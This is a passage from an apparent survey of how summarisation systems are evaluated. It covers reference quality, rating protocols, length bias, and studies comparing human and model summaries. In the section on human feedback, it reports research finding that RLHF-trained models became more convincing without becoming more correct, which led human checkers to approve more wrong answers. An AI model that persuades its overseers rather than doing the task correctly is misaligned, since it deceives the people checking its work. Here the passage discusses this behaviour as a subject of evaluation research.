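The lowest-rated reference in the table was the only one that ordered the systems correctly. The matching phrases suggest why. With standard references, the four-word sequence that contributed most to the winning WMT system's score was the German for ", he said." (commas and full stops count as words), which matched 28 times. With paraphrased references, the top matches were informative phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

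Three systems chosen for being difficult are a small sample, and the paraphrases separated them by only 0.2 BLEU points at a time. Across all 22 systems in the 2019 test, the effect was in the same direction but smaller. Tau rose from 0.72 with the standard translation to 0.79 with its paraphrase, and the best-rated references also reached 0.79. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters may have marked the paraphrases down because a sentence is harder to check when its structure departs from the source's. If so, the paraphrases were better than their ratings suggest, but this would not explain why the two sets rated above 90 failed.

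Zhang and colleagues cite this work as an earlier sign that the quality of references matters, but it is at least as good evidence that the style of references matters. Even references that raters liked very much led to wrong rankings when they shared a style with the weakest system, as can happen in the two-dimensional model.

Adding more references of the same kind helped little. With the two standard translations together, BLEU had a tau of 0.75, lower than with a single paraphrase. *References Matter* (2025) reports a similar limit for summaries. Extra references improved correlations for the older systems in SummEval, but not for language models' summaries in another dataset, GUMSum. Professional references can still be useful. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that language models ranked whole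 systems best, but older reference-based metrics did best on individual passages. The second result surprised them, and they could not yet explain it.

### Why the experts beat GPT-3 and the freelancers only matched it

Wang and colleagues used the expert summaries as a new standard for ROUGE, and also asked three people to compare other summaries with them on 50 articles from each dataset. Scores ranged from −3 to 3, with 0 meaning as good as the experts' summary. GPT-3 scored below 0 on every quality. The "prompted for elements" version first answered questions about the people, dates, events and results in the article, then wrote a summary from its answers.

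| Summary | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, GPT-3 | −0.18 | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.72 |
| CNN/DM, prompted for elements | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.28 |
| XSum, GPT-3 | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −0.56 |
| XSum, prompted for elements | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.22 |

This appears to contradict the tie between GPT-3 and the freelance writers. The difference could plausibly come from the writers, but not from the model, because both studies used text-davinci-002. The experts knew news writing, spent about twice as long on a CNN/DM article as the freelancers did, and had two colleagues check every summary. They spent longer writing one sentence for XSum than the freelancers spent writing 50 words. If care improves a summary, the experts' summaries should have been better than the freelancers'.

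The rating also favoured the experts. The scale was anchored to their summary, so raters had it in mind as the model of a good answer, and a different but equally sound choice of facts could look like an omission. The raters also scored the same four qualities that the experts had been told to aim for under the protocol, whereas GPT-3 had only been asked to summarise the article, in one sentence for XSum. Once GPT-3 was prompted to include the protocol's elements, its deficit in relevance fell by about 60% on both datasets, and its deficit in coherence almost disappeared on CNN/DM. Much of the experts' lead therefore came from knowing what the summary should contain.

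In the freelancers' comparison, the raters didn't know who had written each summary, and the researchers had matched the summaries' lengths. Wang and colleagues don't report how long GPT-3's summaries were or whether their raters knew the source of each one. But the freelancers' comparison had very low agreement between raters, which could have hidden a lead as small as the experts' lead over GPT-3. Most of GPT-3's deficits were under half a point on a scale from −3 to +3, and they were reported without margins of error.

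The two results can both be right. A summary written quickly by a competent freelancer was about as good as GPT-3's, and one written more slowly by experts with a checklist was probably somewhat better, though by less than the ratings suggest. The same raters never judged both kinds of human summary, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the writing and how much from the rating. Researchers returned to the question in 2026 with newly written human summaries and stricter rating.

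## Were the raters rewarding something other than a good summary?

ROUGE scored GPT-3 higher relative to its rivals when the references were better. But the case against ROUGE also depends on human raters' preferences, and the raters may not have been judging how well a text summarised its article. If they simply like smooth, detailed prose, a system could be preferred for writing that way, and ROUGE's low scores for GPT-3 would be less of a mistake than they seem.

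Yixin Liu, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues examined this possibility in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, posted in December 2022. They had people rate the same summaries in four ways and published the ratings as the RoSE dataset.

### Four ways to rate a summary

The comparison used 100 CNN/DM articles and one pool of Mechanical Turk workers. The summaries came from 12 fine-tuned systems and, separately, from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), T0, BRIO and BART. The four rating protocols differed in what the workers saw and what they had to decide.

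| Protocol | Shown with the summary | What the worker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | Nothing | How good it seems, imagined as the summary of a longer news article |
| With the article | The article | How well it captures the key points, and only those |
| With the reference | The reference | How similar the information is, whatever the wording |
| Content units | The reference and a list of facts from it | Whether the summary contains each fact |

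For the first three protocols, three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5, and they often disagreed. For the 12 fine-tuned systems, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 when workers saw the summary alone, 0.27 when they saw it with the reference, and 0.22 when they saw it with the article. For content units it was about 0.75. Checking whether a text contains one fact is much easier than deciding whether it captures an article's key points, so the higher agreement doesn't make content units a better measure of quality.

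An atomic content unit is a single fact from the reference, written out with just enough context to make sense. The RoSE researchers wrote the units themselves, which took two to five minutes per reference. A summary's score is the share of the units it contains. Because this is a measure of recall, longer summaries have an advantage, so the researchers also computed a normalised score that penalises any summary longer than its reference:

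$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{units matched}}{\text{units in the reference}}\times e^{\min\left(0,\;\frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)}$$

Here |s| and |r| are the word counts of the summary and the reference. The researchers set α to 2 for CNN/DM because that value removed the correlation between score and length.

One of their examples is an article about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The reference has 29 words and yields nine units:

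- Chelsea did not get a penalty.
- Ospina clashed with Oscar.
- Ospina clattered Oscar.
- Ospina plays for Arsenal.
- Ospina is a goalkeeper.
- The clash happened inside the box.
- Oscar is Brazilian.
- Oscar went off at half-time.
- Didier Drogba replaced him.

BRIO's summary contained seven of the nine, all but the box and Drogba, for a score of 0.78. GPT-3's contained three, for 0.33. It left out Oscar's nationality and the half-time substitution, and it called Ospina only "the opposing goalkeeper". It reported instead that television pundits thought Chelsea should have had a penalty, which earned nothing because the reference doesn't mention it. At 58 words, GPT-3's summary was twice as long as the reference, so the length penalty multiplies its score by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which leaves 0.20. BRIO's 44 words bring its score down to 0.60.

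Workers who read the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. They could disagree so sharply with the unit count because content units measure how much of the reference a summary recovers, which makes the count only as good as the reference's choice of facts. Both systems reported that Oscar might have had a concussion, probably the most important news in the story, but neither got credit because the reference omits it. The clash and the clattering are one event but count twice.

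### GPT-3 came first and last

These are the average scores in the comparison that included GPT-3. The references have no score in two of the columns because raters would have been comparing each reference with itself.

| Summary | With the article (1–5) | Alone (1–5) | Content units | With the reference (1–5) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 3.72 | 0.268 | 2.74 | 69.5 |
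| BART | 3.52 | 3.58 | 0.367 | 2.93 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 3.51 | 0.429 | 3.07 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 0.295 | 2.84 | 61.6 |
| CNN/DM reference | 2.94 | 2.85 | – | – | 54.9 |

Workers who had the article in front of them rated GPT-3's summaries highest and the reference summaries lowest. The 2022 GPT-3 study lacked this direct comparison. The result agrees with the ratings in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*.

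When people had to compare the summaries with the references, they ranked the systems BRIO, BART, T0, GPT-3, from best to worst, and the content units give the same order. Of the six pairs of systems, this order agrees with the one from workers who read the article on two and disagrees on four, a tau of −1/3. Counting words therefore does not fully explain GPT-3's low ROUGE scores, because people who could recognise a paraphrase also placed it last when the reference was their standard.

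The first two columns show that workers who had never seen the article ranked all five kinds of summary in the same order as workers who had. Those without the article could not have known whether a summary was accurate or had picked out the right facts. The RoSE researchers concluded that workers had a prior preference for GPT-3, and warned that this preference might also be driving the ratings made with the article.

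The table also contains some evidence against that reading. GPT-3's lead grew when workers had the article, from 0.14 to 0.24 over BART, from 0.21 to 0.27 over BRIO, and from 0.39 to 0.52 over T0. If workers had favored GPT-3 only for its prose, reading the article shouldn't have helped it. The differences are small and have no published margins of error, but there is no sign that checking against the article hurt GPT-3.

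### Length and the 12 fine-tuned systems

The paper's best-known correlations cover the 12 fine-tuned systems and exclude GPT-3. Across those systems, average ratings made with and without the article had a Pearson correlation of 0.926. The ratings made with the article also had a correlation of 0.875 with each system's average summary length, which ranged from about 56 to 78 words.

The correlation of 0.926 suggests that seeing the article made almost no difference to the ratings, but this may be because the article had little to reveal. SummEval's experts had found such systems almost perfectly consistent on CNN/DM, so the systems hardly differ in accuracy. If nearly all the facts are right, raters lose little by being unable to check them. XSum would have been a harder test, because systems fine-tuned on it often add unsupported details, but the RoSE study compared these protocols only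 on CNN/DM.

ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.840 with ratings made against the reference and −0.212 with ratings made against the article. For 12 systems, the negative figure can't be told apart from zero, but the positive one is far outside the range of chance. Other reference-based metrics gave quite different results:

| Metric | Tau, ratings with the article | Tau, ratings with the reference |
|---|---|---|
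| ROUGE-1 | −0.212 | 0.840 |
| BERTScore | −0.182 | 0.779 |
| QAEval | 0.515 | −0.076 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.667 | −0.168 |

Lite³Pyramid is an automatic version of an earlier form of content-unit matching. Both it and QAEval measure how much of the reference's content appears in the summary, and neither subtracts much, if anything, for extra words. That probably explains why their scores agreed with the ratings of workers who liked longer summaries, while ROUGE's F1 score, which penalises unmatched words, did not. These data don't support a general claim that reference-based metrics correlate negatively with human ratings, because the correlation was about zero for ROUGE and BERTScore and clearly positive for Lite³Pyramid.

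Length may also explain much of the conflict between the two groups of human ratings. Their correlation across the 12 systems was −0.247, although both were supposed to measure whether a summary had the right content. Longer summaries did better with the article (0.875) and worse with the reference (−0.550). A partial correlation estimates how the two sets of ratings would be related among systems of equal length:

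$$r_{ab\cdot L}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{aL}\,r_{bL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{aL}^2)(1-r_{bL}^2)}}=\frac{-0.247-(0.875)(-0.550)}{\sqrt{(1-0.875^2)(1-0.550^2)}}\approx 0.58$$

Controlling for length changes the correlation between ratings from workers who read the article and workers who read the reference from negative to positive. The two groups would probably have agreed fairly well on fine-tuned summaries of the same length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.87, but it suggests that they disagreed mainly about length. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between ratings made with and without the article only to 0.74, so length only partly explains why those ratings agree.

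### Is a preference for longer summaries a bias?

People may favour a longer summary because it looks thorough or because it contains more of the news. In RoSE, the length of individual summaries correlated slightly more strongly with ratings from workers who had the article (0.55) than with ratings from workers who didn't (0.43). That fits the second reason better, since only someone who has read the article can tell that the extra words cover more of its key points.

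An earlier pilot study, reported in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), found the same mixed reactions. People preferred short summaries when asked about verbosity but judged longer ones better overall.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested the effect of length directly. Yang, Chen and colleagues had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The better document was nearly always the longer one. In the 300 comparisons that the researchers later repeated, the lawyers had initially chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time. For the repeat, the researchers generated a new version of each weaker document that was longer than the excellent one, and the same lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time.

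If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of length's contribution L and leaves the contribution of everything else, Q, as it was, then

$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L$$

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. By this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage. Yang and colleagues caution that it may not all be bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. Legal documents are also much longer than news summaries, and lawyers may expect thoroughness from them.

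In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of padding. They rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a slightly negative correlation with human preference (−0.12), although automatic reward models tended to favour them. Together with the lawyers' choices, this suggests that raters prefer longer text mostly when the extra length adds content, or at least appears to.

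Extra content doesn't always improve a news summary. A reader who wanted 55 words may not want 75, but a rater who doesn't have to choose a length will rarely mark a summary down for the extra words. Careful instructions can reduce this problem. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters had to imagine that each summary had its own word budget and judge how well the summary used that budget. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

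Length does not explain GPT-3's lead over BART in RoSE, because both systems' summaries averaged 69.5 words. The length check in the 2022 GPT-3 study also found little effect, though it was a weak test. Length is a better explanation for part of the references' lower scores, because they averaged 14.6 words fewer than GPT-3's summaries and the workers were judging how many key points each summary captured.

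### Did human feedback train GPT-3 to please raters?

The RoSE researchers suggested that models fine-tuned with human feedback may overfit to human evaluation. They describe text-davinci-002 as trained on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. A model trained this way could learn what raters like in any text, such as a confident tone or well-connected sentences, and score well on summaries without getting better at choosing what to include.

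The RoSE results are compatible with this idea but don't test it, because RoSE doesn't compare the same model before and after training on human feedback. Workers who saw only the summaries also preferred BART to BRIO and every system to the references, and BART had no training on human feedback. So raters preferred some summaries to others, whatever the reason, even among systems that nobody had trained to please them.

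The researchers also compared two ways of predicting a worker's scores with the article, using four workers who had each rated about 20 articles. The worker's own scores without the article correlated with these scores at 0.404, while other workers' scores with the article correlated at only 0.188. Personal taste evidently matters a great deal in these ratings, but individual differences in taste mostly cancel out in an average over many raters. Taste would raise GPT-3's average only if the workers shared it, and this comparison measures how much they differ.

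A shared taste is not necessarily a bias either. Readers want a news summary to be clear, and they can judge that without opening the article. They can also see that a CNN/DM reference reads like disconnected bullet points or ends with a link to another story. Workers who saw nothing else gave the references 2.85, which may be a fair score for how well they read. A taste becomes a problem when it outweighs more important qualities, such as accuracy and the choice of facts, or hides failures in them.

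Readers can prefer a text for its style alone. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with paraphrases by a language model, so the content should have been nearly the same. They favoured the paraphrases most strongly for clarity and excitement. For many of the texts, though, they preferred the human original or had no clear preference.

The best evidence comparing models before and after training comes from other tasks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people check the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. This is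 the kind of overfitting that the RoSE researchers feared, and reading a long passage under time pressure is fairly similar to checking a summary. But text-davinci-002 was reportedly trained only to imitate well-rated text, and a model optimised against a reward may learn to persuade more aggressively. It remains unproven whether GPT-3's summaries benefited in this way.

### Errors that raters miss

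In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo examined what overall ratings leave out. They collected responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of Prolific workers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source text lowered it much less.

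Workers also missed many errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and personally checked a sample of the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

| Requested style | Contradicts the source: workers | Contradicts the source: researchers | Factual error: workers | Factual error: researchers |
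|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the rise in their own figures could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. Assertive responses also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness ratings and overall scores.

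These results combine all three tasks, and a news summary leaves less room for tone to vary than an answer to a how-to question. GPT-3 and BRIO both wrote in the flat style of news reports, so assertiveness probably explains little of the difference between them. The study is sometimes cited for the low scores it found for references. Its text states that references received the lowest overall scores, but this is true only for workers who had first checked for errors, and only by a hundredth of a point. Workers who gave only an overall score put the references third of five, at 3.62, between models at 3.49 and 3.79.

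Several newer studies confirm that people overlook mistakes in summaries in particular. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether people apply that rule or give partial credit, passing a summary with two sound sentences and one false one. They had five language models score every sentence and compared the scores with people's verdicts on whole summaries. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts were closer to the average of the sentence scores than to the strict rule, whichever model scored the sentences.

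The evidence was weaker for CNN/DM. The average fitted better for three of the five models, and only slightly. All five models flagged a sentence in 2% of the CNN/DM summaries that people had passed as faithful, compared with 40% on the worst benchmark. A reviewer confirmed 10 of the 13 flagged CNN/DM sentences as real errors. The 2% figure is probably an underestimate, because an error counted only if all five models flagged it. The researchers' simulations also show that the gap in the correlations can be small even when there is a good deal of partial credit.

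*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that people had labelled consistent with their source, using a language model to suggest possible errors, and found factual inconsistencies in 128. People also disagree about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and their marks overlapped with an F1 score of only 0.34 for longer summaries and 0.28 for shorter ones, even ignoring the type of error.

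Missed errors could overturn the preference for GPT-3 only if they were more common in its summaries than in its rivals', and nothing in these studies indicates that they were. On the BBC articles in the 2022 study, raters noticed BRIO's unsupported claims and marked it down for them. On CNN/DM, where accuracy was high for every system, there were fewer errors to miss. But GPT-3's near-perfect faithfulness ratings elsewhere came from the same kind of quick judgement, so they are better evidence that its errors were hard to spot than that it made almost none.

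Asking more specific questions helps to some extent. When Hosking and colleagues had workers look for errors before giving an overall score, the score followed the errors more closely. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* for rating content separately from fluency, because a single preference mixes the two. But even with separate ratings, a flaw in one quality can lower the rating for another. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers some responses to a different request, the workers rightly marked them as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though an off-topic statement can be true.

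## Does the preference hold for newer models and careful human writing?

Since 2022, researchers have repeated the comparison between human and model summaries with stronger models and reached opposite results. Raters preferred the models' summaries in 2023 and 2024, but preferred the human ones in a much larger test in 2026. As well as different models, these tests used different human summaries, source texts, raters and questions. Most of the newer evidence comes from genres other than news.

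### Model summaries win in 2023 and 2024

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarising single news articles, sets of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and writing Chinese summaries of English news. For each task, the researchers collected 50 source texts from after September 2021, when the models' training data ended. Two graduate students per task compared every pair of summaries, including the references and the output of one or two fine-tuned models. On all five tasks, the students preferred the OpenAI models' summaries to both the references and the fine-tuned models' summaries. Agreement between the students was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.558, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

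Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary, but nobody wrote news summaries for their study. The researchers took the single-article references from the Daily Mail's website, following the method used to build CNN/DM. For the Chinese task, they put the same references through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the output. GPT-4 therefore beat the kind of scraped reference that BART and T5 had already beaten in SummEval. Pu and colleagues wrote that future references would have to come from human experts.

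They also had annotators mark every sentence with a hallucination in the references and in GPT-4's summaries. They report the total for each task and the share that were extrinsic (additions to the source). Multiplying the two gives these counts:

| Task | Misrepresents the source: GPT-4 | Misrepresents the source: references | Adds to the source: GPT-4 | Adds to the source: references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
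| Single news article | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Set of news articles | 3 | 17 | 2 | 45 |
| English news in Chinese | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Code | 6 | 5 | 3 | 41 |

The references had 151 faulty sentences and GPT-4's summaries had 43. But 107 of the references' faults were additions, and Pu and colleagues did not report whether the added information was true. Without the additions, the references were about even with GPT-4 on single news articles, Chinese summaries and code, and clearly worse only on sets of news articles. The counts are also not adjusted for length, and longer summaries have more room for errors.

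*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) compared human and model summaries of research papers rather than news. The human summaries came from published peer reviews, which typically summarise a paper before criticising it. For 30 papers, two graduate students in language technology saw one human summary and one each from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, a small open model from Meta. Without knowing the source of each summary, they chose the best and worst substitutes for the paper's abstract.

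The two models' summaries together received 83% of the votes for best, compared with the 67% expected if the students had chosen at random. The human summaries received the other 17%, about half of what they would have received by chance. But GPT-3.5's summaries received as many votes for worst as the human ones, 36% each. The students also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.06 for best and 0.17 for worst.

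The students mostly explained their choices by how much of the research a summary covered. This puts a reviewer's summary at a disadvantage, because someone introducing a critique has no reason to cover everything in the abstract. The students also judged the summaries without seeing the paper itself, so they could have missed factual errors. Fonseca and Cohen wrote that they were not claiming the models' summaries were superior.

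ROUGE scores matched the students' judgments here. The researchers scored each summary against a different reviewer's summary of the same paper. Even with a human-written reference, both models scored higher than the human writers (24.5 and 24.0 points of ROUGE-L, against 20.6). The summaries were nearly identical in length, but the human writers rephrased much more. Two-thirds of their two-word sequences did not appear in the paper, compared with 34% to 40% for the models.

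### Human summaries win in 2026

Liu and colleagues published *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* in June 2026 as a direct reply to such claims. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets:

| Dataset | What the models summarised | Samples rated |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Long extracts from Chinese novels | 300 |
| SciNews | Research papers, for general readers | 300 |
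| DiverseSumm | Sets of ten news articles on one story | 200 |
| VISTA | Videos of scientific talks | 300 |
| EurLexSum | EU laws in 24 languages | 720 |

Despite its name, CNNSum has nothing to do with the broadcaster CNN. Neither CNN/DM nor XSum was included.

For each of the 1,820 samples, three raters saw the source and six summaries in random order. One summary was the human reference, but the researchers did not tell the raters that a person had written any of them. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

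The human references won between 66% and 90% of their pairings, depending on the model. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness. They scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence, and most of the differences in conciseness were too small to distinguish from chance. This split supports rating content separately from fluency.

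Better prompting reduced the human lead but didn't remove it. In a follow-up with 120 samples, human summaries beat the models on informativeness 71% of the time and on faithfulness 68% of the time. When the models first had to list the source's main claims, these figures fell to 66% and 65%. When the models instead had to check and revise their own drafts, the figures were 69% and 64%. The standard prompts already described in detail what each summary should contain, so the models had the kind of guidance that helped GPT-3 catch up with the news experts in the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues.

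The researchers also had each of the five models write an abstract for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* itself, and found eight errors in the five abstracts. Claude's, for example, named the wrong measure of agreement between raters, and Gemini's misnamed a fact-checking method. Errors like these are easy to miss in fluent text, though five abstracts of one paper are only an illustration.

### Who wrote the human summaries?

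Some of the human references in this comparison were written with help from language models. For the Chinese novels in *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), commercial language models first wrote a synopsis of every chapter. A team of 23 annotators then selected the important events from these synopses, merged them and rewrote the result in their own words, using the models again to find the relevant passage when two synopses conflicted. The models in the 2026 test had to summarise the whole extract in one attempt, so raters on CNNSum were comparing their unaided summaries with human summaries based on model-written synopses.

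The news dataset, DiverseSumm, has a more serious problem because it has no human-written summaries. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built it in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* to test whether summaries capture differences between news outlets. The reference for each story is a list of questions, 2.49 on average, with the different answers found in the articles. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions and extracted the answers, and another model grouped similar answers. People then checked that each answer addressed its question and appeared in at least one article.

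Liu and colleagues describe their references as human summaries taken from the original datasets, but DiverseSumm contains no human summaries. They don't explain what text the raters saw as the human summary of these stories, so the 200 news samples in the main test are not evidence that people write better news summaries than models do.

The other three datasets do contain careful human writing. EurLexSum has the EU's official summaries of its laws, SciNews has news articles about scientific papers, and VISTA has the abstracts of papers presented in talks. But researchers writing an abstract know more about their work than they can fit into a talk, and a model given only the talk can't use that knowledge.

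A smaller test in the study's appendix avoids the problem with DiverseSumm. The researchers recruited 81 workers through Prolific to write new summaries, 24 for each dataset. The workers followed the same instructions as the models and had up to two hours per summary. They could use books and websites but not AI tools. The table shows how far the human summaries led the average of the five models on the same samples.

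| Dataset | Informativeness, original reference | Informativeness, new summary | Faithfulness, original reference | Faithfulness, new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| SciNews | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| VISTA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EurLexSum | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

For news, the new human-written summaries scored 0.44 points higher on informativeness and 0.38 higher on faithfulness, but 0.08 lower on coherence. This is the study's best evidence about human-written news summaries, but it covers only 24 stories and has no published margins of error. If the lead had a standard deviation of 0.75 points across stories, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.3, so a real human advantage is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The task was also harder than most news summarisation because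 it required combining ten articles and reporting where they disagreed.

The human lead on content was larger with the new summaries in every dataset. Liu and colleagues infer that the models had probably seen some of the original references in training, which would have biased the main test in the models' favor. A simpler explanation is that the new writers had the same instructions as the models, while most of the original references were written for other purposes, so the new summaries should have suited the test better.

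The CNNSum result is harder to interpret because its longest extracts run to about 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel, and nobody could read that closely in two hours. The raters faced the same difficulty when they judged whether a summary captured the story. This doubt doesn't apply to DiverseSumm, because ten news articles are a manageable amount to read.

### Is a true addition an error?

Many earlier researchers counted anything a summary added to the source article as an error, even if it was true. Liu and colleagues argue that this made human summaries look less accurate than they were. In their own test, raters could check a claim against reliable outside sources when the article didn't confirm or refute it.

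As an example of the stricter approach, they cite Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, and say that it found model summaries more consistent than human references. Tam and colleagues actually tested whether language models score an accurate summary higher than a faulty one. They paired a reference that they had checked, and corrected where necessary, with a faulty summary from another system. The score was based on how much more probable a summary's words became once the model had the article. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, scored the accurate summary higher on 72.4% of the XSum pairs, but on only 9.6% when the faulty summary consisted of sentences copied from the article. These results concern how well models recognise accurate summaries. Tam and colleagues did not compare the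 accuracy of model-written summaries with that of the references.

Tam and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if a reader could infer everything in it from the article alone. One of their references mentions a woman who fell from Peveril Point, which is a cliff. If it had said "a cliff" instead, they would have counted it as inconsistent, because the article doesn't mention that Peveril Point is one. Under this strict rule, they had to edit about 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/DM ones, usually to remove true information.

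The strict rule makes sense for models, since nearly all the hallucinations from Maynez and colleagues' best system were false. Someone who reads only the summary also can't easily tell a true addition from an invented one. But the rule is a poor way to compare people with models, because a journalist's additions are much more likely to be true.

To find out how much the rule affected their results, Liu and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checking methods, which split a summary into separate claims and look for evidence to support each one. When the methods used both the source and the web as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used only the source, the human summaries scored lower on SciNews, at 0.69 against a model average of 0.74. Science journalists often explain background that the paper leaves out, so this reversal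 is unsurprising.

On the other four datasets, the human summaries stayed ahead by about 0.06 even under the strict rule. The treatment of outside knowledge therefore explains the result for popular science but not the human lead in general. On DiverseSumm the scores were 0.82 and 0.75, though again it is unclear who wrote the summaries that scored 0.82.

The scores with web evidence may also overrate the human summaries. The official EU summaries, the science news articles and the abstracts are all published online, so a search for evidence could return the reference itself, which could then be counted as support for its own claims. Liu and colleagues don't mention excluding such pages. The source-only scores avoid this problem, so they are better evidence for the human lead.

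### Why did the result reverse?

The choice of raters is an obvious possible explanation. Liu and colleagues used one expert with a doctorate for each dataset, including one in journalism and media studies for the news stories. Each expert rated 20 samples. Candidate raters scored the same 20 and qualified if their scores had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert's on all four qualities. Only 167 of the 787 candidates passed. The researchers later dropped any rater whose scores diverged too far from the others'.

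This screening produced much better agreement than in earlier studies. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for the similar ratings in RoSE and 0.07 for overall preference in the 2023 comparison with freelance writers. Some of the improvement must come from removing careless workers, but the test also selects people who share one expert's taste. If the journalism expert cared most about completeness, a rater who preferred short, readable summaries would have struggled to qualify. The study therefore measures what trained raters think under an agreed standard, which may differ from what ordinary readers prefer. The 620 rejected candidates' rankings of the summaries would be the most direct check, but the researchers don't report them.

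Screening is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the human summaries also won when no human raters were involved. The five models judged one another's summaries, but not their own, against the human summaries and chose the human ones in 70% to 95% of pairings. The human summaries also scored better on the automatic fact-checkers.

Scoring four qualities first may also have made the raters think harder about content before they ranked the summaries. This probably helped, since Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed errors more closely when people looked for errors first. But it can't have been enough by itself, because SummEval's experts also scored four qualities and put CNN/DM's references below BART and T5 on all of them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, raters scored the same four qualities, and the expert-written summaries beat GPT-3's. The two studies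 used different models, but they also used different kinds of human text, with website highlights in SummEval and carefully written summaries in Wang and colleagues' study.

Of the possible explanations, the quality of the human writing fits the most results. Human references lost when researchers had scraped them from news pages, roughly tied when freelancers spent 12 to 15 minutes on them, and won when experts or well-instructed workers took longer. This pattern is suggestive but not proof, because no study has varied the writer's time and care while keeping the articles, models and raters the same.

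The length of the source may also matter. Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three equal groups by length and compared the model judges' scores. The human lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest. The models' small lead on coherence also disappeared on longer papers. News articles are much shorter than most research papers and put their main facts first, so the human lead on ordinary news could be smaller than on any of the 2026 datasets.

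### Newer tests on news

The clearest win for journalists on single news articles came against weak models. Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, hired three people with training in journalism or media to summarise 63 Norwegian news articles. The writers had to cover who, what, where, when and why in no more than 700 characters. Volunteers compared a human summary with a model summary, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human one in 138 of 146 cases.

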